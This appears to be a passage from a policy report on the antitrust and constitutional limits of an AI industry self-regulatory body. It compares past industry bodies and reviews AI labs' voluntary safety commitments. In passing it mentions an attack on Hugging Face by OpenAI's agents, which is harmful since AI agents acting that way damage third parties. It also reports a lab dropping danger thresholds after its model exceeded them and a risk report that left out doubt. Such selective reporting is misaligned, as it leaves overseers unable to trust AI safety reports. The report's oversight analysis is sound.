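| Justice Department review letter | Good prospects | Good prospects | Possible | Poor prospects |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, but an odd fit |
| Slowdown or review required by law | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | If the law requires it |
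| New exemption | Already proposed in a Senate bill | Congress could include it | Congress could include it | Congress could include it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research that companies carry out under a contract. Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. If an organisation notifies the government in time, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages, which would reduce the $1.8 billion in damages above to $600 million. The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, which make up much of what the labs want to do.

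The Act does not help with a slowdown, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products, and generally excludes those that restrict members' other research. Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

The 2004 amendment poses a further difficulty for SAFA. It protects a standards body but expressly excludes the companies that take part in it, so SAFA might be protected while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not. To qualify, the body must also be open, balance the interests involved and offer an appeal. 李 reports worries that open-weight developers will find it hard to take part in setting SAFA's standards. If they do, SAFA itself may not qualify.

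A business review letter is quicker. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that labs have been put off asking by the fear that the department will decline to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and it does not stop subscribers from suing. The department can speed up its replies, as it did in 2020 when it promised to answer requests about pandemic supplies within seven days.

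In guidelines issued in 2000, the two enforcement agencies gave a more general assurance that they would normally not challenge a collaboration with no more than 20% of the market, or a research venture that faced at least three other independent research efforts. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. A collaboration among three labs out of five would have failed both tests anyway, unless Chinese labs counted as rivals.

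Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the strongest antitrust protection available without new legislation, and Thomas would use it to start a voluntary SRO. The president must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that stay within the agreement then have a defence in any antitrust case, including one brought by subscribers.

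In 2020 the government used this section to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to people who needed them. Using a law about production to reduce or delay it would be unusual, though the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence. The larger obstacle is that the president would have to approve the agreement, and he has publicly dismissed agreements of this kind.

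If the law requires a slowdown, the labs have not made an agreement, so there is no antitrust problem. A lab that stopped work because of an order under the FRONTIER Act would be safe from antitrust liability even if four rivals received the same order. States can also displace federal antitrust law, but not by leaving regulation to an unsupervised industry board. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, had no immunity for driving cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market, because the state was not actively supervising it.

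Federal supervision has a similar effect. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions, as a cartel would, because Congress had given the SEC power over the practice. The exchange had lost an earlier case, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), after it ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Dallas broker and refused to tell him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision. SAFA would have no supervisor at all, so its founders would be even more exposed to antitrust liability than the exchange was in *Silver*.

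### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver would protect the conversations, but not necessarily a decision to slow down that came out of them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

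On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior US official was more open that month, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The official seemed to be inviting requests for review letters.

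In April, before the September essay, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or review letters. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it when technology changes, while Congress might leave a bad exemption in place for decades. One respondent was willing to consider an exemption because they feared a slippery slope without clear rules.

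Separating the four acts resolves some of the disagreement. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting to give the public confidence in its safety. Both are probably right about testing, standards and inspections, but neither point makes it legally safe for labs to agree to halve their training compute.

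The proposed exemptions from competition law mostly cover sharing information. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July that would exempt labs when they share information about threats. Felstead supports a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would protect the exchange of "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The draft copies a 2015 exemption for companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. A lab might try to describe a joint pause as "assistance", but the word is vague, so relying on it would be a large risk.

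Democrats won heavily in the November elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will investigate companies more. The firm advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. If a lab promised Congress that it would slow down only for its own reasons but told its rivals something different, antitrust plaintiffs could use the contradiction as evidence against it.

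### Europe's test

An American exemption would not protect the labs from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU's internal market, wherever the companies are based. It specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be up to $4 billion for a lab with sales of $40 billion.

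The Commission has already used this power against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the three had not fixed prices or divided a market. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others.

Article 101 does offer an exemption, and it is wider than the American defence in some ways. Companies have to prove four things:

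- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable;
- the agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A shared testing programme could meet all four conditions. An agreement to halve compute would be hard to justify under the third, because the Commission could ask why each lab did not just add safeguards instead. It would also be hard to justify under the fourth if most leading labs joined. The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and agreements to limit output do not qualify.

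European courts sometimes allow a professional rule that restricts competition if it serves a legitimate public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court has since clarified that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and an agreement simply to cut output would probably be one. The EU's antitrust chief has said that competition in AI mitigates risk, so EU regulators are unlikely to be sympathetic to such an agreement.

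### When a private rule binds everyone

The Constitution imposes no similar limit on SAFA as planned, because SAFA would use no government power. Companies would choose whether to join, follow its rules or leave. Constitutional difficulties begin when Congress makes a private body's rules compulsory.

Two coal cases illustrate the principle, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1936 in *Carter v. Carter Coal* because it gave some companies power over their competitors' business. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court accepted that arrangement in 1940. So the labs can draft the rules for an AI body, but a government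 official has to make the final decision.

Courts have recently disagreed about how much control the official needs. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing, and at first the FTC could only approve or reject them. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the rules itself, and even the Fifth Circuit then accepted the rulemaking.

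In 2024, however, the Fifth Circuit struck down the racing authority's enforcement powers because the private body could investigate, bring charges and impose penalties, and the FTC became involved only at the end. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law a year earlier, and the Eighth Circuit also sided with the authority.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that a private company could help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency made the final decisions. The Court then set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit rulings on horse racing and told those courts to reconsider. It does not appear to have settled since then how much enforcement a private body may carry out. The Cato Institute expects an AI body to face the same objections.

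*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerns conduct closer to what an AI body would do. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional. FINRA could continue its proceedings, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. This was a preliminary ruling about one firm and one penalty, and the court did not declare FINRA itself unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

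A pre-launch review makes the *Alpine* problem harder. A brokerage can usually keep trading until the SEC decides, but a lab can't sell a new model that needs a pass, so it loses sales while the supervisor decides. If a model fails on day 12, the SRO could recommend a block the same day, but the law should require the supervisor to confirm or lift it within days, because a three-month wait would in practice leave the decision with the private body, whatever the statute said.

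The supervisor would also need the power to bring its own cases, which Thomas's design includes partly for this reason. The legal risk comes mostly from what the body does to unwilling companies. Courts are much less likely to object to a private body that writes and runs tests than to one that fines a lab or stops a sale.

### The president and the supervisor

Congress used to put work like this under commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for serious misconduct. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, which led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Supreme Court's decision in that case left the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

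A president who disliked an SRO's tests could therefore replace the officials who approve them. But the decision also makes an SRO slightly easier to defend constitutionally, because the doctrine requires accountable officials to have final authority, and officials the president can dismiss are more directly accountable.

If the SRO's board became too powerful, it might lose the protection from presidential control that Thomas counts on. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that members of the board that oversees company auditors were too well protected from removal. Everyone in that case had agreed to treat the audit board as part of the government. An AI body could avoid that ruling by remaining a private corporation, but a court would probably treat it as a public agency if the government permanently chose most of its directors. Congress therefore has to give the supervisor firm control of the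 SRO's rules but not of its board.

Political control also affects the antitrust routes. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* quotes Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward as saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. A review letter from one administration may therefore offer little protection under the next, and a slowdown could last long enough to span both.

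### What SAFA could do under present law

| Power | Position today |
|---|---|
| Publish tests and certify auditors | Available, if the process is fair to outsiders |
| Circulate incident reports | Available, without launch dates, prices or other commercial plans |
| Test a member's model and report to that member | Available |
| Expel a member that hides an incident | Available, with a fair hearing, as long as the firm can still sell its models |
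| Make every member wait for a pass | Risky; the founders should ask for a review letter first |
| Stop all members when one model fails, or cap their computing power | Needs a Defense Production Act agreement or a statute to be reasonably safe |
| Bind Meta or any other company that refuses to join | Needs a statute and a government supervisor |
| Inspect a prototype that a lab will not show | Needs a statute |

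SAFA could therefore perform all four of its reported functions without new legislation. Its founders could also accept outside inspectors, because agreeing to inspections doesn't reduce anyone's output. They could also set fines by contract. A fine for hiding an accident would be fairly safe legally, but a fine for training too fast would be good evidence of a cartel.

Labs can try to avoid the competition-law problem by acting separately, each announcing its own pause and its own reasons. But a lab in a race would sensibly want to promise to halve its training if its rivals do the same. Such a conditional promise is the most likely to make a slowdown hold, but legally it looks like an offer that rivals could accept. Even a lab acting in good faith may therefore find that its lawyers won't approve a pledge its rivals can rely on.

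## How industry bodies and voluntary promises have worked so far

Self-regulation has worked best where firms needed to keep their membership of the industry body and a public regulator was ready to act. If antitrust law leaves the AI labs with a private body and separate promises, they will have little need to stay members and will face little pressure from a regulator. The evidence comes from brokers, nuclear operators, chemical makers, electricity companies and the AI companies' own record since 2023. It is uneven, because researchers can't compare members with non-members in every industry. They could for chemical companies, where members did worse, but not for nuclear operators or brokerages, because every American utility that runs a reactor belongs to the nuclear industry's body and brokerages must join FINRA.

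### FINRA and repeat offenders

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a payment. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm with more offenders than usual.

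These records come from BrokerCheck, a public database that FINRA runs. Employers and customers could therefore look up the offenders, but many offenders kept working anyway. The study can't show whether brokers would behave better under a public agency. It also counts only recorded misconduct, so a regulator that caught more offenders would look worse.

FINRA could have predicted much of the harm that brokers did to investors. In 2015, its economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin found that the 20% of brokers who looked riskiest based on past information accounted for more than 55% of later harm. FINRA's database is also incomplete, because arbitrators can erase complaints at a broker's request. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who had complaints erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend again.

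FINRA has since gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that FINRA labelled none in the first year, while the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding bad brokerages, but zero is still strikingly low. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The same could happen with AI. If a lab could save $20 million a year by skipping tests and the self-regulatory body caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to make skipping them unprofitable.

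Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, which is supposed to prevent this, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Counting the independent seats on an AI body's board would not reveal this kind of drift.

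The best argument for FINRA is that it has the money to inspect firms. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it oversaw directly, while FINRA and the SEC together examined more than half of brokerages. A change in the law in 2012 moved mid-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators, and Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar (2019) compared them with advisers who stayed under the SEC. Complaints against the advisers who moved rose by 30% to 40% relative to the others, and rose most where the state regulator had the least money. Both the SEC and the state regulators are public, so the study is stronger evidence for funding regulators well than for any particular kind of regulator.

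### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spend about two weeks at a plant, watch how people work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but the utilities' chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare.

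The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also sets its premiums partly by INPO's grades and requires its members to belong to INPO. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a utility that left INPO could have trouble running its reactors at all.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Because every utility belonged to INPO, nobody can separate these causes.

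The best account of how INPO works is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on interviews and internal documents. The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Congress had also tied them together financially by requiring every operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

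Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the plant's owner, and the owner's top two executives soon left. INPO helped force them out, but only after the public regulator had stopped the plant earning money.

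INPO also had an advantage that AI labs lack, because most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies. An engineer could help a neighbouring utility fix its reactor without helping a rival win customers.

### Chemical makers without sanctions

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main association required its members to sign up to codes on pollution, accidents and transport. In the early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

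Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity, and compared the result with typical emissions for a plant of that size and type. Members started out polluting more than similar companies and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want a better reputation without doing the work to earn it.

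The study relies on emissions that plants report to the government themselves. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data don't capture. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used a method designed to account for that choice and found a similar result for 1988 to 2001, with members' plants emitting 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

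The same two economists found, however, that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. One plausible explanation is that members had more reason to press one another about explosions, which embarrass the whole industry, than about routine emissions from one plant, which attract little attention. An AI body might similarly do well at preventing spectacular break-ins but badly at preventing problems that are slow or hard to see, such as a gradual weakening of tests.

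### The grid before and after 2003

Electricity companies formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable and relied on companies to follow them. By the late 1990s NERC itself wanted its standards to be legally binding, because competition was giving companies more reason to cut corners, but Congress did not act.

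On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, an alarm system failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An investigation by the two governments found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of the failure, had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. The investigation's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 compulsory standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light later paid $25 million over a blackout in 2008.

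A simple comparison can't show how much reliability improved, because large blackouts are too rare and the grid has changed too much. NERC's history more clearly shows how long voluntary rules can last without a plan to make them compulsory. Its standards became binding only after a disaster, 39 years after it began. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a precise roadmap from voluntary to compulsory rules for AI.

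NERC was also slow, even though its standards have legal force. After a 2011 winter storm froze power plants in Texas, staff at NERC and its federal supervisor recommended protecting plants against the cold, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021, another storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and more than 200 died. The first mandatory national standard for preparing plants for cold weather took effect in 2023. NERC's draft standards need two-thirds of a weighted vote by industry members, so the companies that would pay for a rule can delay it. An AI body that let labs vote on its tests would risk the same delay.

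### Which conditions frontier AI shares

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years | NERC since 2007 | Frontier labs today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing membership | The firm can't trade | Trouble with insurance | Loss of a good name | A company can't opt out | Small |
| Outside inspection | Regular | Regular, by peers | None | Regular | When a lab agrees |
| Public regulator behind the body | SEC | NRC | Environmental regulators, but not for the codes | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Partial and improvised in the US |
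| One firm's accident hurts the rest | Weakly | Strongly | For accidents more than for pollution | Directly, through the wires | Uncertain |

A lab that SAFA expelled could keep selling models, so SAFA is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' environmental programmes and found signs that a real threat of expulsion discouraged heavy polluters from joining just for the label. Insurance might make expulsion from SAFA a stronger threat without a new law. Insurers can't cover a catastrophe, but they could charge a lab without a certificate more for ordinary liability cover, as the nuclear insurer charges poorly graded plants more.

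Labs do admit inspectors, but they largely set the terms. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that those terms matter a great deal. Factories there were required to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants and gave a random half of them assigned auditors, who received fixed pay from a central fund and had their accuracy checked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. Google's plan for the FARO would let each lab choose and pay its auditor, and the White House accord doesn't rule this out. Changing who pays would cost very little, and hardly any other reform in this field is supported by a randomised trial.

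There is also good evidence that self-regulation works better when a government regulator is watching closely. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American factories that had promised the government to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to follow through where regulators inspected heavily, and those with a poor record were the least likely to. The June restrictions gave labs some reason to fear the US government, but they were not based on a published rule that a lab could have complied with in advance.

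It is harder to judge whether an accident at one lab hurts the others. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped to persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. But Anthropic was still able to raise a huge sum from investors four months later, so the accident did not obviously hurt OpenAI's closest competitor. Customers who lose trust in one lab can move to another, which nuclear utilities' customers could not do. A much worse accident might turn the public against all the labs, but a body created in response would come too late to prevent that accident.

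### What companies did with their 2023 and 2024 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looks for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

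The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but its other figures fit 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them.

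A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some scores may also be too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since companies may have already planned to do the things they were scored on.

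The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is the closest thing in AI to a comparison of members with non-members, and the result is much more favorable than the one for Responsible Care. But the Forum admits only frontier developers, which also have the most staff to write public reports, so the gap is weak evidence that the Forum restrains anyone.

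The promises of 2024 were more demanding. At a summit in Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. By November 2025, eight of them had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

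*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to the immaturity of the science.

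The criteria are deliberately ambitious. The scores depend on judgement and measure what a company wrote down, so a careful lab with a short document could score badly. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which came third. The findings about wording are more useful than the scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to say later that they broke a promise. Several measured their risks against their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression.

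Some companies did not meet even their own written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. It also dropped specific danger thresholds from the final framework after Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

### The assessments of 2026

The scores for Anthropic apply to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a broader ranking in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic led in five of six areas. The experts still criticised its military work. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry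 was failing to counter existential threats. That same week, WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review, probably the same index, which found that leading companies were quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The institute's grades deserve some caution because it is a campaigning group, but anyone can easily check whether a company has reversed a published policy.

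Rankings like these depend on what companies publish, which can leave out a lot. For example, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the speedup had already exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

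The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But the public version left out the doubt, which mattered because METR thought the company might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. No outsider could have spotted this omission by reading the published report. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had made a related criticism, objecting to Anthropic's use of a staff survey and to an argument that overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

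Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report that made the criticism possible. The August report also disclosed an embarrassing failure, an eleven-month gap in a misuse filter that the company had not noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The terms of outside review have since improved. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. For the larger assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact confidential facts, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing facts mattered. This is much better for readers, who otherwise can't tell whether the company allowed a review because it was favourable. METR took no payment for the work, as Bot Mutiny notes, although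 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

### The newest pledges

On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish estate where he had met technology leaders in September. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop the ten principles, which are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Under the principles, people should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

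Another of them holds that prudence at the frontier is common sense. No lab could break it, because it asks for nothing specific. It is also unclear who has promised what. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that calls the companies signatories, but Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that commitments be precise, aimed at particular companies, and verifiable by the public.

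The September accord with the White House has become easier to check. LaCasse reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for its four commitments. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

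### Capture by industry and by politics

Critics expect the labs to capture an AI SRO because they would fund it, supply its experts and perhaps hire its staff later. Gartner's Nader Henein told the trade publication CIO that self-regulation would inevitably produce conflicts of interest. FINRA's record offers some evidence for this view, and the Gujarat experiment offers stronger evidence.

Supporters reply that public agencies are captured too, and they have many examples. One is the Federal Aviation Administration, the kind of agency Amodei wanted for AI in July. A House committee concluded in 2020 that it had delegated too much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

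In a similar case, staff at the nuclear regulator, the NRC, suspected in late 2001 that FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dangerous cracks, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. INPO's inspectors had also missed the hole, so having both a private body and a public regulator did not guarantee that either would catch the problem.

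Studies disagree on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes public officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers across 284 cases and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show their skill. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) had an especially good test, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers attributed the gap to the states' concern for their local economies and partly to their smaller resources, and found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it.

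The reply rebuts the view that a public agency is automatically independent, but it doesn't show that public agencies and industry bodies face equal risk. A public agency does not normally need the largest firms it regulates to agree to fund it, and its records are open to Congress and, in part, to the press. Thomas's levy on computing power and independent board would reduce some of these differences, but SAFA has announced nothing comparable.

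Politics can also weaken a public tester, even without industry pressure. Kahn reports that the director of CAISI resigned in July after about three months, while officials in the administration were fighting over which agencies should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Rejecting people who have worked at AI labs is a reasonable precaution against industry capture, but it excludes many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned to do it at a lab.
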